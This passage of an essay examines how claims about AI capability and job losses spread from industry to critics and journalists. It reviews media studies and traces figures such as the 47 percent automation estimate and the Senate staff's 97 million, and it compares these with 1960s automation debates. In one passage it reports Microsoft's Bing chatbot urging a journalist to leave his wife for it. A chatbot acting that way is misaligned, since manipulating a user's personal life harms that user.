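In November 2023, OpenAI fired Sam Altman and rehired him within five days, and many people posted their opinions about AI. In *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) studied what those people took for granted. They collected about 1,900 LinkedIn posts by searching for Altman's name, and about 1,700 posts on X from people at AI-related organizations, including companies, government bodies and nonprofits. Of the LinkedIn posts, they read only the 50 most popular that tagged Altman and ten from each main cluster of hashtags. About 280 of the X posts mentioned Altman or OpenAI, and they read a handful of these for each cluster of accounts.

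The study describes two tactics for dealing with criticism. The first, "premediation," is talking about the future as though it had already begun, so that present complaints look small. Posters on LinkedIn speculated that OpenAI had a new algorithm, Q, that was a step toward AGI, and wondered whether machines would come to dominate humanity. Next to that prospect, a biased hiring program seems minor. Other posters treated Altman's return to OpenAI as a turning point in history, and one compared him to Hercules.

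The second tactic, "preclusion," is to accept that a problem exists and present the industry as the best party to solve it. People using it wrote in posts that AI was too complex for regulation to contain, that its fate could not be left to those who did not understand it, or that the technology community needed stronger rules of its own. Preclusion could explain why companies sometimes seem to welcome a critic's premise. A company can agree that AI is dangerous and then say that only experts should handle it, and most of those experts work for companies. Sanders also starts from the premise that AI is dangerous but concludes that governments should ban the most powerful systems, so a critic can accept the premise without accepting the companies' remedy.

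The labels "premediation" and "preclusion" fit almost any behavior. A company that talks about the future and ignores bias can be accused of premediation, and one that discusses bias and offers a fix can be accused of preclusion. Checking these charges would require looking at what companies did next, for instance whether those that asked for regulation supported a binding bill. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which fits the charge of preclusion. Stanusch and Rogers did not compare any company's statements with its later actions.

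Stanusch and Rogers also use "the AI industry" loosely. Many of the LinkedIn posters were looking for work, selling courses or promoting cryptocurrency, and someone who praises Altman's courage may only be advertising a leadership seminar. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect people's privacy, so readers cannot judge the tone.

Stanusch and Rogers's sample from X is more relevant to shared premises because it includes critics, who took two main positions. Some argued that governments had to regulate quickly because nobody could trust the companies to regulate themselves. Others objected that white men ran the industry and tolerated racism, including bias against Palestinians. Neither complaint depends on AI being extraordinarily powerful. Stanusch and Rogers also found no noticeable discussion of AI's effect on work, so these critics were not repeating the job replacement claim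 either.

This is modest evidence against the idea that critics usually argue on the industry's terms. It rests on a few dozen posts from a single episode. That episode was about who controlled a company, so it invited complaints about control. Stanusch and Rogers also found the critics' organizations by searching Google for phrases such as "AI justice" and "AI harms," which was likely to turn up professionals who had already thought about hype.

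### What the New York Times added

In *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Jascha Bareis, one of the hype researchers in the Hendrix interview, studied both company texts and news coverage. He examined the websites of six chatbots, using archived copies to see how the sites had changed, and public statements by 17 prominent figures in technology. He also read 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, which he picked by hand from several hundred search results. From the metaphors and stories in this material, he concluded that four building blocks had produced the excitement about chatbots.

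Bareis first describes "strategic ignorance," in which companies presented programs that predict text as though they were stores of knowledge. In 2023, ChatGPT's opening page read "Ask me anything!" and Meta's used nearly the same words. Bareis notes that the pages for Google's Gemini, IBM's WatsonX and Mistral's Le Chat, half of his sample, were more restrained, so companies could choose to avoid the most extravagant advertising.

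The second block is people's fascination with a machine that behaves strangely. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him that his marriage was unhappy and urged him to leave his wife for it. Readers were disturbed and curious, and Bareis argues that fear drew as much attention to chatbots as praise did. An unsettled journalist could therefore spread the claim that chatbots are powerful without meaning to help Microsoft.

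The third is the battle. Headlines described an "arms race" among technology companies, and Bareis found that the newspaper's reporters and editors used this language more than the chief executives did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the Times that he was sometimes concerned when people talked about a "race." This matters for the inevitability claim because a common argument for it is that no company can slow down while its rivals keep going. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, made that argument in the newspaper when he said the company could not simply let Bing replace its search engine.

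The fourth building block is talk of apocalypse or salvation. Bareis's main examples are the 2023 letter asking for a pause and a one-sentence statement two months later from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement's phrase about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. The speech is an unusually clear record of a claim passing from its writers to a politician, but it does not show that the claim came from developers, because independent researchers also signed the statement.

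Bareis's list of 17 figures includes Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but also Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Nick Bostrom and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He assembled it by following people who referred to one another. Because he defines hype as "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible" and describes those who produce it as indifferent to whether they are right, the list labels Bengio a source of hype before anyone has examined his argument. Bareis reports that one story of doom and redemption runs through the statements of executives and those who warn about AI. To show this, he would have needed to collect statements from each group separately and compare them.

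Bareis does not check the claims he classifies as hype, and some have held up better than others. In May 2025, von der Leyen said she had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. Scientists and campaign groups accused her of hype, and Bareis repeats the accusation. At the end of 2026, her forecast looks much better than the accusation. Bareis also wrote that chatbots' problems with logic were unsurprising given how they work, but models have since improved enough to make that judgment outdated too. He advises critics to ignore people who spread hype, or else to challenge their right to speak, because disputing their claims only brings them more attention. Critics who follow this advice have no way to notice when one of those people is right.

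### Who gets quoted

Counting sources gives firmer results than looking for metaphors. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Industry provided a third of the sources, six times as many as government and nearly twice as many as universities. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers.

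People often misquote the figure of one third, perhaps because the original announcement did. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gave it as the share of articles that rest on industry sources. A year later, the institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* gave it as a third of the individual sources identified. The difference matters because a single article can quote several sources, such as an executive, a minister and a professor.

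The 2019 study tracked decades of news coverage of the 150 most-cited AI academics in the UK and the same number in the US. About 16 percent had ties to industry, and this group received 65 percent of the news mentions but only 18 percent of the academic citations. More than half of the academics in each country had never appeared in the news. Several journalists told the researchers that they were short of time and went back to people who reliably gave good quotes. One said they received at least one email a day that mentioned AI.

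So a claim can spread widely out of convenience, without anyone trying to persuade. The researchers also warned that cause and effect might run the other way, since companies were hiring professors who were already famous. A person's employer is also a poor guide to what that person believes. Hinton worked for Google and Yann LeCun for Meta, so a count of affiliations would record both as industry sources, even though Hinton fears that AI could wipe out humanity and LeCun does not.

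Industry had a larger share in a newer count, although that count covered a different country and newspaper. Hanna Barakat, a researcher at the public interest firm The Maybe, sampled the New York Times's AI articles from January through March 2024 for her analysis *Selective Perspectives* and recorded everyone they mentioned or quoted. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry and 6 percent for civil society organizations. The newspaper covered Musk and Altman more often than anyone else.

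Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that reporters who wanted an expert on what a system could do typically chose someone from industry. They called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" and tended to introduce academics and campaigners as skeptics, whatever those people had actually said. Capability claims therefore usually came from industry, and people who raised doubts looked like contrarians. Quotes from company leaders are weaker evidence of this reliance on industry, because stories about technology companies will naturally quote the people who run them, sometimes while holding them to account. One article in the sample, for example, reported that a court had thrown out a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group that studies online hate.

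Her best example is a sentence about competition between the US and China. The reporter wrote that civil society groups and academics feared weaker regulation of tools that "could kill jobs, spread disinformation, and disrupt elections." The article didn't name any of them or explain their proposals, so readers learned only that the critics, like the promoters, believed AI was very powerful. Some of those groups may have had a careful case about particular products that the reporter cut for space, which could make them seem to share developers' assumptions.

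### Cautionary coverage

Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, finds little support in the research as a whole for a common complaint in the technology industry, that the press is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. He cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found positive evaluations of AI and an emphasis on economics, and a Canadian study that found very few critical voices. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) connects the Canadian pattern to public policy as well as business. Ottawa launched a national AI strategy in 2017, and governments have since committed more than $1 billion to AI. Nielsen concedes that most of the studies he discusses predate the surge in stories about chatbots, and that early research found British headlines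 alternating between great promise and imminent danger.

The largest recent study, however, found that the morals of news stories about AI differ by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, October 2026) compared 8,924 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The researchers used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story in one sentence and then reduce it to a few keywords. People who checked a sample of 100 articles judged most of the keywords at least moderately relevant. In the North American papers, the morals leaned toward words such as "skepticism," "risk," "exploitation" and "greed." Elsewhere they leaned toward progress, prosperity and cooperation.

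North American stories were about 15 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral. Piper and Pearman suspected that North American newspapers are more negative about everything, so they also analyzed 4,000 articles that had come up in their search but were not mainly about AI. The models rated 41 percent of the North American articles in this group as negative, compared with 33 percent of those about AI, so the newspapers were if anything slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects. When the researchers compared only stories with the same tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15 points to 5.

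The gap looks solid, but the explanation is less certain. According to the instructions in the appendix, the models rated how a story portrayed AI, not its general mood. One version of the question was "Is AI positively, negatively, or neutrally represented in this story?" An article that makes AI look bad will usually have a cautionary moral, so comparing only articles that portray AI equally negatively would shrink the gap whatever its cause. The question also makes little sense for an article that is not about AI, and in those cases the models may have rated the whole story instead.

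Coverage can be hostile in tone and still take its premises from industry. Piper and Pearman's list of cautionary keywords includes "responsibility," "safety," "security" and "trust," words that companies also use about themselves. An article built around Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs would count as cautionary, even though the forecast came from the head of an AI developer. A report on Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, which accepts no developer's premise and shows the product failing, would also count as cautionary.

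The existing counts don't show how many cautionary stories are of each kind, because Piper and Pearman did not record who was quoted and Barakat did not score the morals. But both studies cover the New York Times in early 2024, and Piper and Pearman have released their data. A researcher could check who supplied the claim about what AI can do in each story with a cautionary moral. If it was usually an executive, that would be good evidence that hostile reporting takes its assumptions about AI from the companies.

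### Reading the critics

Almost all of this research examines the claims that companies and journalists make about AI. Barkett and Zhang and colleagues read only what companies publish, and the news studies look at how journalists interpret it. Showing that critics borrow developers' assumptions would also require reading what critics write, such as union leaflets, campaign groups' reports, opinion pieces and sermons. The closest material in these studies is the collection of X posts by Stanusch and Rogers, but critics wrote only some of those. Two studies from outside this group come closer: *Why They Disagree* maps the steps in speakers' arguments about AI risk, and the study of Senate hearings follows how legislators changed their minds.

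None of the research on company texts or news coverage tests whether the claims it studies were true. That is a reasonable division of work, since a person can study how Altman writes about history without settling when AGI will arrive. But "hype" means a claim that goes beyond the evidence, so anyone who uses the word should give readers some account of the evidence. Without that account, a study of rhetoric cannot show whether a critic who repeats a claim was fooled or correctly informed.

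A better study would start with several hundred texts by critics and record which of the three claims each text makes, whom it cites for the claim, and whether it keeps the original's conditions. It would do the same for a comparison group of critics who wrote before 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. Recording the conditions matters because a single critic can keep some and drop others, as Sanders did in February 2026 when he dropped Amodei's "if" but kept one of his own.

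## Job-loss figures traced from industry to its opponents

Percentages are easier to trace than assumptions because the digits usually stay the same while people change the words around them. Of four examples about jobs, one came from Oxford, one from OpenAI and one from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bernie Sanders's staff produced the fourth, using a method adapted from OpenAI's research and a model that OpenAI sells.

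### The 47 percent

The best-known figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), not from an AI company. They wanted to estimate which American jobs computers might take over. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read job descriptions in O*NET, the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, and labeled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that computers could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They then trained a statistical model on these labels to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations from nine traits, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. Occupations that scored above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers.

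To check the model, Frey and Osborne hid half of their labels and had it predict them. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score showed that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but it could not show that they were correct because, as Frey and Osborne noted, people will know whether a job can be automated only after somebody has automated it.

They also wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. But in The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines*, researchers traced most headlines about massive job losses to this one study. They also traced Australia's main forecasts to it, as well as calls there and elsewhere for a universal basic income. As the claim spread, "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" became the next ten years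 or so.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, protested that "our study wasn't even a prediction." But in 2013 they had suggested treating the probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon," so readers had some reason to take the 47 percent figure as a forecast.

Other economists got much lower numbers by looking at differences between workers in the same occupation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) found that the share of US jobs at risk fell from 38 percent to 9 percent once they allowed for the variety of tasks people do. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later estimated the share at 14 percent across its members.

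Osborne and Frey replied that truck drivers all do much the same work, and that companies simplify tasks to suit a new machine, as farmers did for the tractor. They also pointed out that the 9 percent estimate used workers' sex, education and income, so a woman with a doctorate who drove a taxi would count as safer from automation than a man who had done it for decades. Most usefully, they noted that both rival studies relied on the same 70 labels for what machines can do. The estimates range from 9 to 47 percent, but they are all based on one group's opinions in 2013.

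Some of those opinions have held up better than others. Frey and Osborne thought low-wage work was most at risk and cited mathematicians as workers protected by their creativity. Ten years later, researchers at OpenAI found that better-paid jobs were generally more exposed.

### Exposure and a worked example

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. They counted some tasks as exposed through a chatbot such as ChatGPT alone, and others only if somebody built additional software around the model. They did not distinguish tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one.

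The result depends heavily on whether additional software is counted. The human raters estimated that 3 percent of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. With other software and image tools, up to 49 percent had half or more of their tasks exposed. The usually quoted figure, 19 percent, comes from giving half weight to tasks that needed extra software. The raters were the researchers and people who had already reviewed models' answers for OpenAI, so they knew the models better than most of the occupations. One of their calculations gave barbers fairly high exposure.

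*Science* published a revised version of *GPTs are GPTs* in 2024. The new abstract put the share of jobs with over half their tasks affected at 1.8 percent for a model with a simple interface, and at just over 46 percent with current and likely future software. Tech Brew (2024) reported both numbers, but wrote that AI "could perform" the tasks, a much stronger claim than that it could affect them. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* used the same ratings and found that AI could do the whole job, without much oversight, in only about 1 percent of cases.

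Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people and half of their tasks are exposed to AI. Workers use AI for half of those tasks, because some employers haven't bought it and some managers don't trust it, and it saves them a third of the time the tasks would take. If all tasks take equally long, AI frees about 8 percent of working time (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3). That equals the working time of about 83 people, but a headline calling the occupation "50 percent exposed" might lead readers to expect 500 layoffs.

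Even the 83 may keep their jobs. If the work gets cheaper and customers order 9 percent more of it, everyone is as busy as before. An employer with six people in the occupation saves only half of one person's time, which is not enough to cut a whole job.

If AI did every exposed task in the example with no human help, it would free half of the working time. Exposure is therefore closer to a limit on what a given model could do than to a forecast of what employers will do with it. That limit moves as models improve, and all three fractions in the example have probably risen in many occupations since 2023.

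### Ninety-seven million jobs

In October 2025, Sanders was the senior opposition member of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). His staff on the committee warned in the subtitle of *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade, well over half the total.

To get the number, the staff gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the tasks listed for 774 occupations in O*NET, 15,638 in all. They asked it to rate whether AI, including robots, could automate each task within ten years, with the options no, yes with a person involved, partly or fully. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double. The decisive step was "converting this score to a percentage of employees displaced." They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in each occupation, and the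 results added up to 97 million.

The staff cited a study by Eloundou and colleagues as the basis for their work. That study, by OpenAI researchers, estimated where AI could save time. Converting its estimates into displaced employees means assuming that employers adopt AI wherever it works, that they turn the saved time into layoffs, and that cheaper work brings in no new customers. The study left all three questions open. If the 1,000-person occupation scored 50 percent, the staff's method would apparently record 500 lost jobs.

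GPT-4.1's training data also presumably included years of articles about the 47 percent figure, so its ratings partly repeat earlier forecasts. Of all the figures here, this one best fits the charge of criti-hype, because an opponent of the AI companies treated the output of a company's product as evidence of how powerful such products will be.

The staff were open about much of this. They labeled the main tables as ChatGPT's prediction, wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen," and called the figure "one potential future in which corporations decide to aggressively push forward." Sanders was less careful on the day of release. Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had released a report "finding" that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs, and that "I am afraid it may be an underestimate." Axios' *AI could erase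 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) noted early on that the analysis was based on ChatGPT. The Daily Beast's headline, *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs*, changed "nearly" to "more than," although the story's first sentence was correct.

The staff's summary also omits other conditions that appear elsewhere in their document. In a table, the staff quote UnitedHealth, the health insurer, as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls to the best resource," which means that software will route the calls. The summary omits the last four words, which makes it seem that the company said AI will handle over half its calls. The same table includes a statement by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that some jobs will need more people and that "it's hard to know exactly where this nets out over time." The summary keeps only his expectation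 that the corporate workforce will shrink. The staff also wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted the loss of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide, but the bank had said that AI could expose the equivalent of that many jobs to automation.

They also quoted companies' financial filings and remarks to investors, which are better evidence than the chatbot's ratings. JPMorgan Chase told investors in 2025 that it expected its operations team to shrink by about 10 percent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 percent. It put the productivity gain at more than 40 percent. If the business did not grow, a gain of that size would let the bank do the same work with nearly 30 percent fewer people. An employer's plan can also turn out wrong, but it reflects adoption and demand, which the 97 million figure does not.

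### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) made Amodei's forecast public in May. The journalists paraphrased him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years. Amodei did not explain in the interview how he had arrived at the numbers, so critics could not check them as they had checked Frey and Osborne's calculation.

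Opponents of the industry agreed with Amodei at once. In the same article Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, said that entry-level jobs for people under 30 were "going to be eviscerated." The Senate HELP Committee minority staff kept Amodei's words "could" and "entry-level," though they put the journalists' paraphrase of him in quotation marks. They also said that Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, had "echoed this warning" a month later. But Farley had warned that "literally half of all white-collar jobs" in the country could go in the next ten years, which is a far bigger claim because most white-collar jobs are not entry-level.

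This was still happening eighteen months later. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) left "entry-level" out of its headline but restored it in the summary. The summary still gave the timeframe as one to five years, without adjusting for the time that had passed since May 2025. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covered three job-market scenarios published by Anthropic, but its headline presented only one outcome.

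Sometimes Amodei, rather than a journalist, dropped the qualifications. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* quotes him telling Fox News, "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems," so an opponent who repeats "will" is quoting him correctly.

Unemployment has so far stayed far below the forecast level. The US rate was 4 percent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The early end of the forecast's range has passed, but the forecast runs until May 2030, so it has not yet failed. Lichtenberg reported that McCrory, the Anthropic economist, does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably before mid-2027, though McCrory noted weaker hiring of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI.

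### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers' announcements seem like stronger evidence because they concern particular jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. It added AI as a reason in 2023.

In the first eleven months of 2025, employers blamed AI for 54,694 planned job cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). In the same months of 2026 they blamed it for 142,393, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's share rose partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Total announced cuts were down 41 percent from the year before, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

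Even so, the 2026 count is far below the pace the Sanders staff forecast. Losing 97 million jobs in ten years would mean losing an average of 9.7 million a year, and employers have been announcing AI cuts at less than 2 percent of that rate.

The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. CME Group (2026) recorded that employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total. The number had fallen below 1,400 by October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI did not improve that much in a month, so the totals evidently depend on when a few large companies make their announcements and what they choose to say.

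Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to use automation to cut its product supply staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. CME Group warns that the Challenger count does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

Critics accuse some firms of "AI washing," or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers can present its layoffs as modernization, which investors will like better. The headline of Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) added that "the labor data isn't buying it." The accusation is hard to prove against any one company because outsiders rarely know what managers would have done without AI. According to the article's summary, Challenger and the data firm Lightcast advise employers to specify in their plans which work AI changes,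 and this is also a reasonable test of a company's claim. For example, if an insurer says which claims its software now processes, its former employees can check whether that is true.

Companies can also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. In May 2025, Axios described chief executives who were holding back job listings until they knew whether AI could do the work, and who did not want to admit it. Axios itself required managers to explain why AI would not be doing a job before it approved the hire. Challenger would not count an unfilled post because it is not a layoff, so the published number could be too high for some firms and too low for others. In November 2026, more of the companies that blamed AI were consumer goods makers and insurers, which do not sell AI and gain less than software companies do from advertising its power.

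Politicians have also stretched these counts. Rep. Foushee's office (2025) quoted Challenger's figures of 153,074 cuts in October and more than 1.1 million for the year in a report on AI and jobs. Those figures include layoffs for all reasons, and employers had attributed only about 48,000 of the 1.1 million to AI by then.

### Using the figures to bargain

The staff report that gave the 97 million figure states that "there is nothing inevitable about the impact of technology on our society." It calls for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and the right for workers to elect at least 45 percent of large companies' directors. Most of these demands would make as much sense if the number were 5 million. The report opens with the gap between wages and productivity since 1973, and someone who expected nothing from AI could accept that argument.

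The same goes for unions. A union negotiating a multi-year contract has good reason to ask for protection against an outcome it considers unlikely, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. A forecast only has to be plausible to justify asking for that protection.

The size of the figure matters more when people decide how much to ask for. If AI freed 8 percent of everyone's time, as in the worked example, employers could cut a 40-hour week to about 37 hours without losing output. A 32-hour week would require savings of 20 percent. The exaggerated figure may also weaken the case for retraining. If AI were about to take 54 percent of software jobs and 40 percent of nursing jobs, it would be hard to say what people should retrain for.

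A second defense is that Amodei was warning about a product his own company makes, and people usually give extra weight to statements that damage the speaker. He told Axios that critics respond to his warnings with "You're just hyping it up," and that they should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right.

A prediction that AI can do a junior analyst's work does not clearly go against Anthropic's interest, because the job losses would harm workers, while the customers are their employers. One AI company, Artisan, put up billboards telling businesses to "stop hiring humans," so at least one seller thinks job loss is a selling point.

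Amodei's tax proposals are better evidence of sincerity. In the same interview he suggested taking perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model and redistributing it, and said this was obviously "not in my economic interest." In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for human work, governments might have to fund a basic income by taxing the companies involved or raising taxes on capital gains. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) noted that executives, including Amodei, had been talking less about job losses and more about opportunity as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. His essay went against that trend, which is hard to explain if his warnings are only marketing.

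OpenAI's proposals have come to resemble Sanders's. In April 2026 the company published a plan for the transition to superintelligence that included higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, support for displaced workers and a four-day week. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* (2026) called threats of superintelligence "bizarro marketing" and doubted that the industry's lobbyists would work for any of these policies. A company risks very little by proposing higher taxes before a legislature takes them up.

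## Earlier technologies on which promoters and opponents agreed

Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs has until 2030 to come true. The deadlines for most forecasts about older technologies have passed, so we can see how opponents fared when they accepted promoters' claims.

### Automation

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of activists and academics, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about revolutions in weapons, human rights and production. Its members included the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the auto worker James Boggs, and Todd Gitlin and Tom Hayden of Students for a Democratic Society. They called the revolution in production cybernation. It joined computers to self-regulating machines and would, they wrote, produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labor. Because most people can buy things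 only if they have a job, the goods would go unsold while the jobless went without. The committee wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

The committee thought the country should "accept the process" of technological change and even speed it up, though some people had suggested slowing it to give industry time to adapt. Only one item in the committee's program, government licensing to regulate the pace of cybernation, rested on the assumption that anyone could control that pace.

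Business leaders had been describing the same future for years. The historian Jason Resnikoff traces the word "automation" to a Ford vice president in 1946 and follows it in his book *Labor's End* into the speeches of presidents, union leaders and Marxists. *The Robot Revolution That Never Came* (2022), a review of the book in Catalyst by the urban planning professor Chris Tilly, explains that the two sides differed mainly about what to do next. Promoters such as the consultant John Diebold implied that everyone would benefit without much effort. Walter Reuther, the head of the United Auto Workers, wanted retraining and a fair division of the gains. Further left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the committee's analysis and added that capitalism could not solve the problem.

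The most quoted statistic on jobs lost to automation came from John Snyder, president of U.S. Industries, which made automated machinery. He said that machines were replacing 40,000 workers a week, or about 2 million a year. *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet* (Robinson, 1965), in the Detroit Free Press, reported that he had no meaningful data to support this. Between 1.5 and 2 million jobs did disappear each year, while employers created 2.5 to 3.5 million, but the losses had all kinds of causes, including bankruptcies, worn-out factories and shoppers switching breakfast cereals. Rep. Foushee's office made a similar mistake in 2025 when it used layoffs of all kinds in a report on AI.

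Instead of using Snyder's number, the committee relied largely on official statistics, which gave it better grounds for worry than he had. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent throughout the 1960s, and the committee estimated that 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count. Output per hour had been growing by more than 3.5 percent a year. The committee also quoted Johnson's own labor secretary, Willard Wirtz, who had said that the average new machine had skills equivalent to a high school diploma. But the committee was wrong to conclude that machines had caused the unemployment.

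Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which reported two years later. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission rejected the "extreme view" that a glut of productivity would soon make paid work obsolete. The commissioners reasoned that if output per hour rises by 3 percent in a year and the labor force grows by 1 percent, the economy has to grow by about 4 percent to keep unemployment steady, unless people work shorter hours. Between 1953 and 1960, the labor force grew faster than before, but economic growth fell from 5.2 percent a year to 2.4 percent. The commissioners calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising.

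They also looked for a sudden jump in productivity and found only a modest acceleration. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the decades before. But more than half of that increase came from farming. Outside agriculture, the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent.

By August 1964, five months after the committee wrote to Johnson, unemployment had fallen to 5 percent. It was 3.8 percent when the commissioners reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014). The committee could have pointed to the escalating war in Vietnam, because it had argued that military and space spending was hiding much of the unemployment. Howard Bowen, the commission's chairman, expected the war to reduce unemployment further, but he credited the fall up to that point to tax cuts and other budget measures that began in early 1964. If machines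 had made millions of people unnecessary, neither a tax cut nor a war would have put them back to work so quickly.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that Congress had appointed the commission "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment," so its conclusion was convenient. Still, the commissioners had different interests. Reuther, two other union leaders and several executives signed the report. Snyder was a member until he died in April 1965. His replacement, Thomas Watson of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. Reuther's group complained that the report lacked urgency, and two of the executives that it undersold technology.

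The commissioners nevertheless recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work. The committee's main demand therefore did not depend on the forecast about machines. The forecast may even have hurt that demand, because once unemployment fell to 3.8 percent, opponents of a guaranteed income could point out that the jobs had not vanished.

Resnikoff thinks the shared belief did greater harm. In his account, managers promised to lighten work, but then used new equipment as a reason to speed it up and hire less skilled people. Critics who were preparing for the end of factory work paid too little attention to how bad that work was becoming. Hayden and Gitlin sent student organizers to mobilize the masses of displaced workers. Gitlin later admitted in frustration that they had never managed to show how many jobs cybernation was destroying. Jacobin's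 *The Weakness of Labor, Not Automation, Is the Greatest Challenge Facing Workers* (2023) similarly criticizes both optimists and pessimists about automation for seeing the workplace as management does.

Tilly accepts the point about speedup but thinks Resnikoff goes too far in playing down the machines' role. Tilly calculates that output per manufacturing worker more than doubled between 1947 and 1974, and he attributes most of the increase to better technology. Employment held up because cheaper goods sold in larger quantities and because new equipment kept breaking down until people learned to run it. Promoters were right that the machines worked, and opponents were right to take them seriously, but both were wrong about how many people employers would still need.

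### Containers on the docks

West Coast dockworkers made a similar forecast at about the same time and acted on it more successfully. In the 1950s, ships still carried most cargo as loose sacks, crates and barrels, which gangs of men moved by hand. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) had won rules that limited the size of a sling load, set the number of men in a gang and required some goods to be handled more than once. Employers wanted to replace this manual work with machines and, increasingly, with standard metal containers that a crane could lift.

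Harry Bridges, the union's president, and his colleagues concluded that they could resist for only so long. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, they saw that job-by-job "guerrilla warfare" over new machines would end in a showdown, so they negotiated instead. Under the ILWU's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960), the union gave up its restrictive rules and let employers change methods and use labor-saving devices. In return, according to Time's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation*, members were guaranteed 35 paid hours a week, and a man with 25 years' service could retire at 62 on $220 a month. Anyone who worked until 65 got an extra $7,920.

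The union and the employers both assumed, correctly, that machines would do the work with far fewer people. Time gives the example of a Matson ship. Loading its containers had once taken 14-man gangs twelve shifts, and now a ten-man gang needed two. If one gang worked each shift, the labor fell from 168 man-shifts to 20.

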